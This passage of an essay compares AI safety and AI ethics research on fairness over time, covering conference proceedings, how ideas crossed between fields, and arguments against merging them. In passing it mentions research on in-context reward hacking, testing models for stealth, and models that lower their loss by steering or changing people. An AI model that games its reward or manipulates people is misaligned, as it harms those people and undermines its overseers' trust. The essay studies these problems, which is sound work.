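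- Combined methods. Auditors could use interpretability tools to look for bias, while safety researchers could involve affected people in deciding which human values a system should follow.

The history of fairness dynamics mostly supports starting with problems that the two fields share. At Berkeley, researchers in the two fields shared a campus and even a student, but the 2020 reference lists do not reflect this contact. The oracle researchers came from a different community, but they adopted performative prediction as soon as they saw that it addressed their problem.

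Roytburg and Miller's proposals would need some changes to help here. A benchmark that tests a model once can't detect harm that builds up over several rounds of retraining. A useful one would have to simulate those rounds and record both whether the system learns to steer people and which group ends up worse off. Requiring technical researchers to co-author papers with social scientists would not have brought Perdomo and colleagues together with Krueger and colleagues, since both groups were technical. Mixed review panels look more useful, because a reviewer who knew strategic classification could have pointed Wang and Huang to Kleinberg and Raghavan's work.

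### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring safety and ethics together. It is a non-profit founded in 2024, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. Its president is Stuart Russell, who founded the alignment centre at Berkeley. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second annual conference in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026).

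The proceedings of the 2026 IASEAI conference include papers from both fields, such as one on testing advanced models for stealth and another on fairness in recommender systems based on language models. In their study of the divide, also published by the conference, Roytburg and Miller observe that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Research on fairness over time is hard to find in the proceedings. Of the 58 titles, 25 were checked, and none mentions strategic classification, performative prediction, feedback loops or long-term fairness. The closest is *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, by Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh. The absence of these terms is weak evidence, because the other 33 items might include such a paper and a title does not always reveal the subject. If three of the 58 items were about fairness over time,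 a random sample of 25 would miss all three about 18% of the time.

Researchers in fairness dynamics were still publishing. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed that performatively stable models can cause severe polarisation and predict much less accurately for some groups than for others. They also found that earlier fairness methods often fail when the model changes its own data, and developed methods that guarantee both stability and fairness. The paper appeared in March 2026 in the machine learning track of AAAI, a large general AI conference.

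EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access in algorithms, had a more promising mix of papers in 2025. Its *Accepted Papers* include *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, about aligning a model with people who want different things, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The programme also included *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*. All three were "non-archival", meaning they were presented but not published in the proceedings, so a study based only on proceedings would miss that both subjects appeared at the same conference.

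Bringing AI ethics and AI safety researchers together may not be enough to connect the two literatures, because research on fairness over time is not well known throughout AI ethics. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) told a European workshop on algorithmic fairness that its community had paid little attention to the ethical problems of performative prediction. They called for computer scientists and philosophers to work on these problems together. An ethics researcher at a joint conference might therefore know no more about the subject than the safety researchers.

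### What helped ideas to cross

The clearest connection between the two literatures is the 2023 work on self-fulfilling forecasts. It was possible because Alex Pan told the researchers that the other literature existed, and because the mathematics matched closely enough for them to check which of their results were new.

Wang and Huang built on the same economics as Kleinberg and Raghavan but did not cite them, so shared mathematics is not enough to connect the two literatures. Having someone work in both fields, as Milli did, is not enough either. The 2024 paper on in-context reward hacking by Pan, Jagadeesan and others better shows what such people can do, because it brought researchers from the two fields together on one problem.

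Critch and Bohdal et al. both set out to connect the fields, but did so through broad themes such as good governance and social stability. Neither used a definition or result from fairness dynamics that could have changed the argument. Critch might have used social burden, and Bohdal et al. a model of when bias grows and when it levels off.

These are only a few cases, and successful attempts are easier to find than failed ones because they leave citations. They still suggest an easy experiment. Researchers writing a safety paper about feedback or gaming could send a draft to someone who works on strategic classification or performative prediction, and fairness researchers could do the reverse. Comparing the references before and after would show whether the reader had found something the writers had missed.

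### The case against merging

Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics to become a single discipline. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious, and accept that some disagreements cannot be resolved. The two fields may recommend incompatible measures, forcing a choice between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that their focus on what the fields share may have led them to underestimate the value of confrontation. Compromise can weaken regulation or help a company look responsible without changing what it does.

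Separate groups can also notice different faults in the same idea. For example, a model that lowers its loss by changing people could be optimal by the standard of Perdomo and colleagues but a failure by that of Krueger and colleagues. If the two groups had shared a framework from the start, they might have settled on one definition of success and missed what it left out. This is speculative, but the oracle researchers did benefit from arriving with their own question about honesty, because they could use the theory of performative prediction without accepting its usual goal.

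In a merged field, the larger side might also set the agenda. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at the conferences they studied, and that hardly any safety papers mentioned race. A joint programme committee with the same balance of researchers could easily treat the question of which groups lose out as a minor topic.

Another danger is that people in one field invoke the other's concerns as cover, without changing their own methods or priorities, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. A safety team could do this by mentioning fairness in an introduction and then reporting only average results. Measuring outcomes for each group would be a real change, because it could show that a system with good average results had made some people worse off.

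Even a sincere interest in fairness can distort the concern. Both Critch and Bohdal et al. present fairness partly as a means of avoiding catastrophe. If biased lending turned out not to contribute to the collapse of civilisation, that part of the case for studying it would disappear, but the borrowers would still have lower credit scores. Fairness researchers have good reason to want a field in which that harm matters in its own right.

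These are objections to forming a single discipline with shared priorities, and they don't apply to reading and citing each other's work. A fairness researcher who thinks that alignment research neglects disadvantaged groups can make that criticism more precise by citing the alignment papers that report only averages. A safety researcher who thinks that work on performative prediction overlooks manipulation can likewise point to its definition of the optimum and propose a different one.
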